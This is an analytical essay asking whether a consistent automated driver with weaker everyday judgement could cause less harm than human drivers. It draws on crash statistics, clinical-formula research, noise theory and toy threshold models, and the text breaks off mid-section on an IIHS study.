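# Can a consistent automated driver be safer than humans if its ordinary judgement is worse?

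## The claim and what it assumes

An automated driver is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, with no human ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Whether such vehicles are safer than people depends partly on how well they drive and partly on how much their driving varies. Most people drive competently most of the time, but now and then they drive drunk, look at a phone or fall asleep. An automated driver does none of these things, so it might cause less harm than human drivers do even if its judgement in ordinary conditions were worse.

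Suppose two people have the same commute. The more skilled driver spots trouble early, leaves generous gaps and brakes smoothly, but a few evenings a month she drives home after several drinks or answers messages on the way. The other hesitates at junctions, brakes later than he should and slightly misjudges gaps. He drives much the same way every day, because he never drinks before driving or touches his phone. A driving examiner who rode along on an ordinary morning would pick her as the safer driver, but she could easily cause more harm over a million miles. Whether she does depends on how often she drives drunk or distracted, how badly she drives then, and how often his everyday errors cause harm.

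### Competence, consistency and room for error

The skilled commuter has the higher *typical competence*, meaning she makes better decisions when nothing is impairing her. The mediocre one has more *consistency*, since his performance varies little between occasions that call for the same action. Her drives home from the bar are *lapses*, times when she temporarily drives below her own normal standard. By this definition, a poor driver on a usual day is not having a lapse, but a superb driver who is slightly tired may be, even while driving better than most people ever do.

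The *safety margin* protects the mediocre commuter. It is the amount of error that the road, the vehicle and other road users can absorb before a crash. A car that drifts a foot to the left usually hits nothing, because the lane is wider than the car and the driver alongside can move over. The margin shrinks with speed, rain and heavy traffic, so a small mistake that is harmless on one street can be serious on another.

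A *tail failure* is a rare failure that is far worse than a system's usual errors and can account for most of the total harm. A driver can cause one through a lapse, such as falling asleep on a motorway. An automated driver could also cause one without any lapse, by doing what it always does in a situation where that is disastrous.

Consistency differs from reliability, which is how seldom a system fails. A car that always turned across oncoming traffic one second too late would be perfectly consistent, but it would soon kill someone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or managing databases, by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it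 always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one part of reliability and argue that both are separate from raw ability, so a less capable system "can be highly reliable within its envelope". This is close to a general form of the claim about driving. They also leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

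Predictability, which is distinct from consistency, here means how well other people can foresee what a driver will do. Rabanser and colleagues use the word differently, for an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. An automated car that braked hard for every plastic bag would be consistent, but the driver behind, seeing a clear road ahead, would have no warning, and that surprise would also reduce the safety margin.

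### Which systems the claim covers

The term "self-driving" covers very different machines. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to classify them, defines six levels by how the human and the machine share the work. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human watches the road and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must stay ready to respond when it signals for help. A Level 4 system can't rely on a human to respond, so it must bring the car to a stable stop itself if something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A Level 5 system also needs no human backup, and it can drive on any road where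 a typically skilled human reasonably could.

The claim about consistency applies fully only to Levels 4 and 5. It does not apply directly to Level 2, or partial automation, because a person who can be drunk or distracted remains part of the safety system. Level 3 is harder to classify. SAE International and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, count it as automated driving, but it still relies on someone who may have stopped paying attention. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a 2026 magazine article, names Waymo's robotaxis as the leading example of Level 4 and places Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2. No system on sale to consumers has reached Level 5.

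The standard's levels do not count automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only briefly and does not drive. A person driving a new car with emergency braking is therefore still at Level 0, so the human side of the comparison already includes some machine protection against lapses.

Every Level 4 system has an operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds it is designed for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Because the domain can be this narrow, a high level doesn't prove high skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, though their task is far easier than that of a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather.

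A narrow domain makes it easier for an automated driver to keep its errors inside the safety margin, because its makers can choose roads where the margin is wide. It also limits what counts as a fair comparison. Scientific American's *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, an early essay by a human-factors researcher, pointed out that human crash statistics include driving in pouring rain, on dirt roads and on steep slopes in snow, whereas much of the data on automated cars then came from western US states, often in good weather. The two commuters share a route to avoid this problem.

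### Counting crashes

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity per million miles driven. Deaths are rare enough that statisticians count them per 100 million miles. In the United States, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), police record about 6.7 million crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or about 2.1 per million miles. The death rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02 per 100 million miles, as reported by Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. A million miles of ordinary American traffic thus produces about two police-reported crashes, and it takes nearly a hundred such stretches to produce one death. (Many crashes involve two vehicles, so the chance that a particular driver is in one is higher than the first figure suggests.)

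Comparisons of incident rates depend heavily on the severity of the incidents counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles had 5.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2025. This rate is not directly comparable with the 2.1 for human drivers, because the companies that run automated vehicles must report some minor damage that human drivers often settle without calling the police.

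In the same estimate, incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but the total number of incidents nearly doubled because the miles driven grew by a factor of about 3.3. Part of the fall in the rate may come from a change in the reporting rules. In June 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, under which companies must report these incidents. NHTSA does not adjust its published counts for distance, because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive.

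The consistency claim is about harm per mile, where serious crashes count more than minor ones. The mediocre commuter could therefore crash more often than the skilled one and still do less harm.

### The argument

In the claim that an automated driver can be worse on average but safer than humans, "worse on average" means that it decides less well on an ordinary mile. If the phrase meant more harm per mile, the claim would contradict itself, because a driver who does more harm per mile is less safe. A driver can have poor typical judgement and still have a low average rate of harm, because a few terrible miles can do more harm than a great many clumsy ones.

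With that settled, the argument has four premises.

1. Much of the harm in human crashes comes from lapses.
2. Automated drivers do not have comparable lapses.
3. The errors that come from their weaker ordinary judgement stay within the safety margin.
4. They add no new failures that do a similar amount of harm in total.

Conclusion: automated drivers cause less harm overall than human drivers on the same roads.

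The premise about human lapses is a claim about what causes crashes. Some drunk drivers who crash would have crashed sober, so sobriety would prevent only some of the crashes that involve a drunk driver. Automated systems cannot drink, but they may also have comparable lapses. A radar sensor can fail mid-trip, for example, and the system may drive below its own normal standard while the fault lasts.

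The argument relies on Premise 3 to justify the words "even if its judgement is worse". Read strictly, the premise implies that weak judgement does nothing worse than annoy the people behind, which is too much to expect of any driver. A more defensible version is that ordinary errors add some harm, but less than the absence of lapses removes. Even this version has a complication, because road users share the safety margin. If the mediocre commuter habitually brakes late, he uses up distance he would need when the driver in front makes a mistake.

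Premise 4 concerns total harm, so it does not matter how strange a failure is. Skeptic lists several errors distinctive of robotaxis, such as driving past stopped school buses and entering closed construction zones, some of which a sober human rarely makes. These errors count against the argument in proportion to how often they happen and how much harm they cause, so even a very rare failure can count heavily if it kills people.

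The automated driver is safer only if its consistency prevents more harm than its weaker judgement and new failures cause together. Someone could find each of these two harms tolerable alone and still reject the conclusion, so it isn't enough to check the premises one at a time.

The argument concerns what would follow if automated drivers' judgement were worse than humans', whether or not it is. This makes the argument hard to test, because a fleet's excellent crash record could come from consistency or from good judgement, and the crash rate alone is not enough to tell which.

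### Vance's estimate and the replies to it

The contrast between average and worst-case performance entered this discussion through *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post by Alyssa Vance on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning. Vance asked why self-driving cars had stalled while other uses of machine learning advanced quickly. She answered that researchers judge most models by their average performance on a test, whereas a car has to match the worst-case performance of humans.

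She supported this with a rough estimate. The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, a success rate of 99.99999999%. (The post prints one nine too many.) For comparison, she cited work on worst-case behaviour by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which had reached about 99.997% with a text-generating model. The human failure rate is lower by around five orders of magnitude.

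Vance's description of the industry is now out of date. She wrote that Google's project still had no large-scale deployment after thirteen years, but by the end of March 2026 its successor had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo (2026). Her framing of the problem has held up better, and it is the opposite of the one in the four premises. She treats the human as the consistent driver and the machine as one that performs well on average but occasionally fails disastrously. She also warned that engineers might build systems that "almost always are safe" and still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated, which amounts to denying premise 4.

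Commenters on alyssavance's post identified a weakness in the estimate that matters for premise 3. ArthurB objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because most wrong decisions can easily be corrected by another. Suppose, for illustration, that only one wrong decision in a million ends in a death. One death per 10 billion decisions would then be compatible with one wrong decision in every 10,000, which is much closer to what machines achieve. RedMan gave the engineers who design roads and vehicles some of the credit for how few errors occur. On this view, Vance's ten nines describe the driver and the safety margin together, and an automated driver on the same roads benefits from that margin too.

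The size of the benefit is a separate question. As dadadarren noted in the same discussion, people have shaped everyday jobs around the mistakes humans tend to make. Lane widths and warning signs, for example, help a driver who drifts or looks away for a moment, but they may do little for a machine that sees the whole road and misunderstands what is on it.

ArthurB's other objection was that the national death rate includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. A rested driver who is watching the road has a much lower rate than one death per 100 million miles, and ArthurB thought a self-driving car should have to match that driver. Douglas_Knight agreed that the median driver is much better than the mean but replied that the mean is what matters, since replacing every driver would remove the bad ones along with the good. But replacement will be gradual, and Douglas_Knight added that the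 first drivers to be replaced would be taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If robotaxis then became cheap enough for people to use them instead of driving home drunk or exhausted, they would start to replace the drivers who do the most harm.

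## When a steadier driver beats a more skilled one

Psychologists were comparing steady rules with skilled people long before robotaxis existed. In the classic study, *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared clinical psychologists with simple formulas that imitated them. Each formula was built entirely from one psychologist's judgements, yet most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

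### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

Goldberg used data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each of the 861 patients had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who saw the scores but not the diagnoses, rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

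For each clinician, Goldberg then found the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's own ratings. The formula multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Goldberg did not use the true diagnoses to build the formula, so everything in it came from the clinician. Unlike the clinician, it always gives the same rating for the same scores.

Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, which would be 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for useless ones. The typical clinician scored .28 and the typical formula .31. Of the 29 formulas, 86%, or 25, did better than their clinician. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the same correlations but a count of 26. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg built the formulas from half the cases and tested them on the other half, 86% still did better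 than their clinician, and when he built them from only a tenth of the cases, 72% did.

A gain of .03 is small, and the copied formulas were far from the best available. A diagnostic rule that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached .44, while the best of the 29 clinicians reached .39.

Goldberg blamed the clinicians' losses on boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which made them rate similar patients differently from day to day. An equation from earlier research on judgement shows how much this cost them:

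*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r* is the clinician's accuracy. *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and *G* is how closely the clinician's weighting matches that sum's. *R*ₛ is the clinician's consistency, or how well the clinician's own formula predicts the clinician's ratings. *C* measures any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. That formula is perfectly consistent and captures none of this insight, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ.

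For the typical clinician in Goldberg's data, *G* was .68, *R*ₑ was .46, *R*ₛ was .77 and *C* was .08. The formula's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or .31. Inconsistency cost the clinician about .07 of that, and the extra insight earned back a little under .05. In copying the clinicians, the formulas threw away some real skill and still came out ahead, because the steadiness was worth more. This is a close parallel to the claim about automated drivers. (The split is approximate, because *R*ₛ counts every pattern that a weighted sum misses as inconsistency, even a pattern the clinician follows faithfully.)

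Dawes doubted that the formulas owed much to the clinicians' expertise. If they did, weights taken from a clinician should beat weights picked at random. He and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients these averaged .30, almost level with the formulas copied from clinicians. Giving every score equal weight did better, at .34, and only 5 of the 29 clinicians beat that. The clinicians' way of weighing the evidence had added almost nothing. That left the formulas' success to be explained by steadiness and by the choice of what to measure and which direction each score should count. Dawes thought people were good at making those choices and that no formula could make them.

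Later research mostly supports Goldberg's finding, but the gains over experts are small. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to judging the severity of heart disease. The formula did better than the people it copied in 42 of the tasks and raised the correlation by .07 on average. The gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data.

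Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers classified firms as solvent or failing. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. Goldberg later reversed the result by rescaling the financial ratios, many of which were highly skewed. A few extreme values can distort a weighted sum that works well on ordinary cases. An automated driver could likewise handle ordinary situations well and fail in extreme ones.

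### Bias, noise and the cost of an error

Goldberg's correlations don't capture constant errors. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) points out that a correlation does not reflect differences in averages. Rating every patient two steps too high would leave a clinician's correlation unchanged. But a driver who always brakes half a second too late could still crash because of the delay, however consistent it is.

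The 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, deals with both kinds of error. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of errors around that average. An earlier article with the same title, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), illustrates the difference with bathroom scales. A scale that always reads four pounds light is biased, and one that gives a new reading every time you step on it is noisy. Kahneman stated the rule that combines the two in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

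mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The average squared error is μ² + σ², where μ is the average error and σ² is the variance. Each error is μ plus a deviation *d*, so its square is μ² + 2μ*d* + *d*². Over many errors the deviations average to zero, so the middle term does too, and the average of *d*² is σ².

By this measure, where lower is better, a judge with a bias of 2 and noise of 1 scores 5 and does better than an unbiased judge with noise of 3, who scores 9. Consistency can therefore make up for a worse average even before safety margins are considered. Kahneman is mostly interested in disagreement between people, such as judges who give different sentences for the same crime. A driver's lapses are closer to what the book calls occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgement from one time to another. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021),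 Kahneman gives the example of doctors, who are more likely to prescribe opioids or antibiotics in the afternoon, when they are tired.

Squared error is still the wrong measure for driving, because it penalises every error, however harmless. Passing a parked van with 80 centimetres to spare instead of a metre does no harm, but driving five centimetres too close to clear it will break a wing mirror or do worse damage. *Noise* accepts that errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm, as Prospect notes in its review of the book, and gives the example of a lift manufacturer, for which overestimating the load a lift can carry is much more dangerous than underestimating it.

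Two of Dawes's critics, Remus and Jenicke, raised a similar objection to the work on clinicians. They argued that correlations were an inappropriate test without a cost function, which is a rule for how bad each kind of mistake is. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of options, such as applicants for a course, and that correlations suit this because they reflect rankings well. He added that his critics had not named a cost function that would make the clinicians look better. His reply works for admissions committees but not for drivers, who do not rank a batch of junctions and handle only the best ones. The cost function for driving is also easy to name, since it stays close to zero until the error uses up the margin and then jumps.

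Similarly, *A Looming Crisis* (Liang, Lee and Horrey, 2014) describes a proposal in distraction research that the longest glances inside the vehicle matter more for crash risk than the average glance. A single ten-second look at the dashboard on a busy road could easily kill someone, even though ten one-second looks may be harmless.

### Adding the safety margin

Suppose that on each demanding occasion, such as when the car in front brakes hard, a driver makes an error of some size. The error might be how late the driver brakes, in units of a quarter of a second. Let *M* be the safety margin in the same units. If the driver's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

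P(crash) = 1 − Φ((*M* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The fraction (*M* − μ)/σ is the driver's room for error, counted in standard deviations. A driver can gain room by making smaller errors on average or by varying less, and the crash probability depends only on the resulting ratio.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from real drivers, and they make crashes much more common than they are on real roads. The margin is 4 units, or one second. The human brakes 1 unit late on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The machine brakes 2 units late on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 units.

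| Driver | Average error μ | Spread σ | Mean squared error | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00135 |
| Machine | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.00003 |
| Machine at break-even | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.00135 |
| Machine with poor judgement | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 0.023 |

The human has three standard deviations of room before a crash and crashes on about one occasion in 740. The machine has four and crashes on about one in 32,000. The human would do better in a comparison of ordinary braking, and the machine's mean squared error is more than twice the human's, but the machine is about 43 times less likely to crash.

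The advantage disappears quickly as the machine's judgement gets worse. At an average error of 2.5, it has three standard deviations of room, like the human, so the two crash equally often. At 3, it crashes about 17 times as often as the human. Raising the average error from 2 to 3 multiplies the machine's crash risk by roughly 700.

This sensitivity is a serious difference from Goldberg's clinic. Dawes found that almost any sensible weights gave nearly the same accuracy, so a steady formula could have quite wrong weights and still do well. In the threshold model, a steady driver whose errors are slightly too large loses all the benefit of being steady. For the argument to work, the ordinary errors in premise 3 therefore have to stay well within the safety margin.

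Which driver is safer also depends on the size of the margin. If rain or heavy traffic cuts *M* from 4 to 3, the original human and machine each have two standard deviations of room and are equally likely to crash. At 2.5, the machine crashes on 16% of occasions and the human on 7%. At 5, the human's risk falls to about 3 in 100,000 and the machine's to about one in a billion. So a machine that is much safer than a person on wide, dry streets can be more dangerous on narrow, wet ones.

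In the extreme case of a perfectly steady driver, an error of 3.9 never causes a crash when the margin is 4, but an error of 4.1 always does. A driver with an error of 4.1 would crash less often if it were less consistent, because errors that varied around 4.1 with a standard deviation of 1 would stay within the margin about 46% of the time. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point about target shooting, where a team that aims off-centre may score an occasional hit only because its shots scatter.

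### What the bell curve leaves out

A single bell curve poorly describes people who usually drive well but are occasionally drunk. Suppose an alert human has an average error of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A crash then requires an error four standard deviations above the average, as it does for the machine, so the two crash equally rarely. Now suppose the human has a lapse on 0.83% of occasions, with an average error of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and crashes in 16% of those lapses. This raises the human's overall crash probability to 0.00135, the figure in the table.

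In this version, lapses occur on fewer than 1% of occasions but account for about 98% of the human's crashes. They raise the mean squared error by less than 5%, from 1.56 to 1.63, but make crashes about 43 times as common. The share of real crashes that come from lapses can't be determined from these figures and would have to be estimated from crash data.

Humans also differ from each other. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that the time gap drivers settled into behind another vehicle ranged from 1.0 seconds at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th. Stable differences between people explained more than half of the variation in each main outcome. In the threshold model, such differences raise the total risk because bad drivers add more crashes than good drivers remove. If half of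 all drivers had an average error of 0.5 and half had 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall crash probability would be 0.0032, more than double what it would be if every driver had an average error of 1.

The machine needs the same scrutiny. Suppose that in a small fraction ε of situations it misunderstands what is happening and crashes half the time, and that otherwise it drives as before. Its overall risk is then

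P(crash) = (1 − ε) × 0.00003 + ε × 0.5

Setting this equal to the human's 0.00135 gives ε ≈ 0.0026. The machine therefore loses its 43-fold advantage if about 0.26% of situations (one in 380) are of this kind. Almost all of its crashes then come from those situations, so better ordinary driving would hardly help. Even if it made no mistakes in the other 99.74%, it would crash only about 2% less often.

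The original estimate of 0.00003 was so low because a normal distribution has thin tails, so the probability of a large error falls extremely fast with its size. An error four standard deviations above the average happens once in 32,000 occasions, and one six standard deviations above happens about once in a billion. A tester who watched the machine brake a few hundred times could estimate the average and spread of its errors quite well, then use the normal distribution to calculate a tiny crash risk. But that calculation would depend on the shape of the distribution far beyond any error the tester had seen. If ε were 0.26%, a tester who watched 300 occasions would have a 45% chance of never seeing one of the situations that cause nearly all the crashes.

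A more detailed simulation gives some support to this worry. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models an automated vehicle whose driving policy, the part that plans its actions, sometimes fails when the vehicle is already in a hazardous state. Policy failures at rates of one in a million to one in 100,000 raised the probability of an accident much more than perception failures at rates of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In the worst case, where the policy could fail in every hazardous state at a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation was above 3%. The policy failure rates already allow for safety monitors that check the policy's decisions, and according to the paper, demonstrating a rate as low as one in a million may be very challenging.

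The comparison depends mostly on how often each driver has a serious failure and how often that failure leads to a crash. The human has lapses on 0.83% of occasions and crashes in 16% of those lapses. The machine misunderstands the situation on 0.26% of occasions and crashes in half of those cases. Each driver therefore crashes this way on about 0.13% of occasions. Typical competence has little effect on either driver's total crash rate as long as it keeps ordinary errors well inside the margin. The toy model supports the idea that a driver with worse judgement can be safer, but it makes the machine's unusual failures as important as the human's lapses. It also treats failures as separate events, although vehicles that run the same software may fail together.

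Expected harm is the probability of a crash multiplied by the average damage when one happens, so a driver that crashes less often can still cause more harm. Suppose ε is 0.1%, so that the machine crashes on about 0.05% of occasions, 60% less often than the human. If its crashes in misunderstood situations do three times as much damage as the human's average crash, the machine still causes about 13% more harm. A car that misreads a stationary lorry and never brakes might well do that much damage, since it would hit the lorry at full speed.

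An automated driver can also be safer if its crashes are less severe. The version with poor judgement crashed 17 times as often as the human, but it would do less harm overall if all its crashes were car-park bumps, each doing less than a seventeenth of the damage of the human's average crash.

### How far a driver resembles a clinician

Goldberg's clinicians had an easier task than drivers do, in ways that affect how much a steady formula gains. All the patients had clear diagnoses, so no one had to judge an ambiguous case. The new patients used to test the formulas also came from the same seven institutions as the old ones. Even between those institutions, the results varied. In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician scored .20 and the typical formula .13. A formula that does better overall can do worse on a particular population, and something similar could happen when a company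 moves its vehicles to a new city.

The clinicians also worked from a fixed list of 11 scores that someone else had chosen. A driver has to decide what to look at, and that changes from street to street. A ball that rolls out between parked cars matters because a child may follow it, but a list of road users and lane markings wouldn't include that connection unless someone had thought of it or a system had learned it from examples. Dawes argued that people are bad at combining information but good at knowing what to look for. A driver facing something new needs the second skill, so here his argument counts against the automated driver.

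Kahneman and colleagues also warn that rules may not be feasible where the inputs are idiosyncratic or hard to code. They advise managers to keep the authority to override an algorithm in clear-cut cases. A bank can hold a loan application for a day while someone checks it, but a Level 4 car has no one at the wheel to overrule it in the second before a collision.

A driver's actions also affect what the driver has to handle next, whereas a clinician's rating of one patient has no effect on the next patient's scores. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane has to deal with that position a moment later, which gives drivers many chances to correct themselves. If a crash required two independent errors beyond the margin, each with a probability of 0.00135, its probability would be about two in a million.

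Consistency can weaken the protection a driver gets from repeated chances to correct an error. A human whose timing varies may misjudge a gap at one glance and get it right at the next. A machine that misreads a scene because of its software may misread it the same way at every update, so a hundred chances to correct the error may help little more than one. But humans have this advantage only for small, fleeting errors. A driver who has fallen asleep won't look again, and a machine may recover when the view changes or another sensor detects the obstacle.

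The evidence hardest to reconcile with the analogy comes from Kahneman and colleagues themselves, who name driving, along with chess, as a skill that people have practised to near perfection. They say that drivers learn over many years in a predictable environment, with immediate and clear feedback, and that there is little or no noise at such high levels of skill. They add that traffic would be impossibly dangerous if drivers disagreed about who goes first at a roundabout. If they are right, replacing human drivers with a steady machine would remove little noise.

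Research on formulas gives this objection some weight. Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which the judges received feedback, reasoning that people rarely get it in real decisions, so the average gain they found for formulas may not carry over to drivers. Four of the tasks they included involved forecasting temperature or rainfall over the next day, where forecasters soon find out if they were wrong. The formulas did no better than the forecasters in any of these tasks, though only four people took part.

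But agreement about what to do at a roundabout reflects how drivers typically perform when they are awake and watching the road, and one of them may still drive into it while reading a message. Practice reduces the ordinary inconsistency that made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate much more than it reduces drunk or drowsy driving. Drivers also get little feedback on these lapses, because most drunk or distracted journeys end without a crash, and a driver who gets home safely may conclude that the risk was small.

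## How much human crash risk comes from lapses

The argument's first premise is that much of the harm in human crashes comes from lapses. The share depends on how often people drive drunk, distracted or drowsy, and on how much each condition raises the chance of a crash. Police reports are weak evidence of both. An officer who arrives after a collision can test a driver's breath for alcohol, but seldom has a reliable record of where the driver was looking.

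### What cameras in the car recorded

The best evidence on distraction comes from filming volunteers as they drive. In the second Strategic Highway Research Program, a large American road-safety project, more than 3,500 volunteers drove for one to two years each with cameras, radar and other sensors in their cars. In 2016 Thomas Dingus and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute published an analysis of 905 recorded crashes that caused injury or property damage. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*, the team compared these crashes with "model driving", stretches of video in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober.

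Distraction was present in 68% of the crashes, but it may not have caused all of those crashes. Coders checked about six seconds of video around the start of each crash for any activity besides driving, such as eating or using a phone. According to Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, they found such activity in 618 of the 905 crashes and in 10,247 (52%) of 19,732 random samples of ordinary driving. Distraction would therefore have been present in about half of the crashes even if it had no effect on safety.

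Among the crashes, the odds of distraction were 618 to 287, or 2.15. In ordinary driving they were 10,247 to 9,485, or 1.08. Dividing 2.15 by 1.08 gives an odds ratio of 1.99. Because crashes are rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks. It agrees with the published finding that distraction roughly doubles the risk of a crash.

If distraction causes all of the doubling in crash risk, half of the crashes with a distracted driver would have happened anyway, and ending distraction would prevent about 34% of all crashes. Dingus and colleagues similarly estimated that eliminating distraction could prevent 4 million of the 11 million crashes Americans have each year, or 36%, according to *Distracted Driving*, an article by the insurer GEICO.

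The doubling is an average over very different activities. *Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016), a summary by one of the study's co-authors, reports that the risk was nearly four times that of model driving for drivers using a handheld phone, and nearly ten times for drivers who were visibly angry, sad or crying. Drivers who were dealing with a child in the back seat had less risk than model drivers. The more likely explanation is that people drive more gently with a child in the car, not that dealing with the child improves their driving.

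Other influences of this kind may exaggerate the harm from distraction. Young points out that nobody matched the samples of ordinary driving to the crashes by time of day, type of driver or distance from a junction. When he used matched samples from an earlier study of 100 cars, all the risk estimates for distracting activities fell. Dingus acknowledges in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* that comparing crashes with model driving also produces higher ratios than comparing them with everyday driving. Dingus reports very few cases in which a driver was simply looking ahead and reacted late or not at all. This suggests that the cameras missed few drivers whose minds had wandered, an error that would have understated the harm.

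The recordings also include few serious crashes. *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, examined 1,465 crashes from the same project. None was fatal, and 42% were tyres striking kerbs. The 905 crashes exclude these tyre strikes, but by IIHS's breakdown about seven in ten of the remaining crashes were still minor.

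An activity that fills half of all driving time is also hard to call a lapse, since many people normally drive that way. This matters little when comparing people with an automated driver, which never eats or texts, but it matters more for what "ordinary human judgement" means, because a person who is never distracted is already a better driver than the typical one.

### Alcohol, distraction and fatigue in the national figures

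Alcohol is involved in many more road deaths than distraction. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 11,904 of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024 (30%) were killed in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, the legal limit in most states. Crashes with a distracted driver killed 3,208 people (8%), and crashes with a drowsy driver killed 644 (1.6%).

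Distraction plays a larger part in ordinary crashes than in fatal ones. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports distraction in 12% of the 6.2 million police-recorded crashes and 13% of those that injured someone. Alcohol seems to show the opposite pattern. Alcohol-impaired crashes accounted for about 17% of the economic cost of all crashes in 2019, well below their share of deaths.

None of these figures establishes a cause. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) warns that its counts show only that an impaired driver was involved. A death would be counted even if the drunk driver was waiting at a red light when someone else ran into the car. Even so, alcohol probably caused most of these deaths, because many of the drivers were very drunk. In 68% of the deaths, at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or more, nearly twice the limit. If drinking that much makes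 a fatal crash ten times as likely, only about a tenth of the crashes involving it would have happened anyway, compared with half of the crashes involving distraction.

Police almost certainly miss many distracted drivers. Some states' report forms have no field for distraction, so it is recorded only if the officer mentions it in the written account. NHTSA cites a separate estimate, based on in-car observation, that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019. That death count is about three times the one based on police reports. The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for crashes because filmed drivers seldom have fatal crashes.

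Fatigue is even harder to detect after a crash. Dingus measured it from drivers' eyelids, counting them as drowsy if their eyes were at least 80% closed for more than 12% of the time. By that test, people were drowsy in about 6% of ordinary driving and 10% of crashes. These rounded figures give an odds ratio of about 1.7, while Dingus's comparison with model driving gives 2.8. Even with video, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* had to exclude 204 of the same 905 crashes, in most cases presumably because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes.

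The national shares can't be added together, because one driver may be drunk, tired and on the phone at once. If every death that involved distraction or drowsiness also involved a drunk driver, recorded lapses would have been present in 30% of deaths. If no death involved more than one of these lapses, the figure would be 40%. Using the 29% estimate for distraction instead raises the upper limit to about 60%. These figures include deaths in which a lapse was present but wasn't the cause, so the share that lapses caused is lower.

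### The IIHS study and PAVE's reply

IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) asked which crashes would remain if drivers were never inattentive or incapacitated. Their paper, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used a federal survey of 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007. In each crash, an ambulance came and at least one vehicle needed towing. The researchers sorted the drivers' contributions into five types of error.

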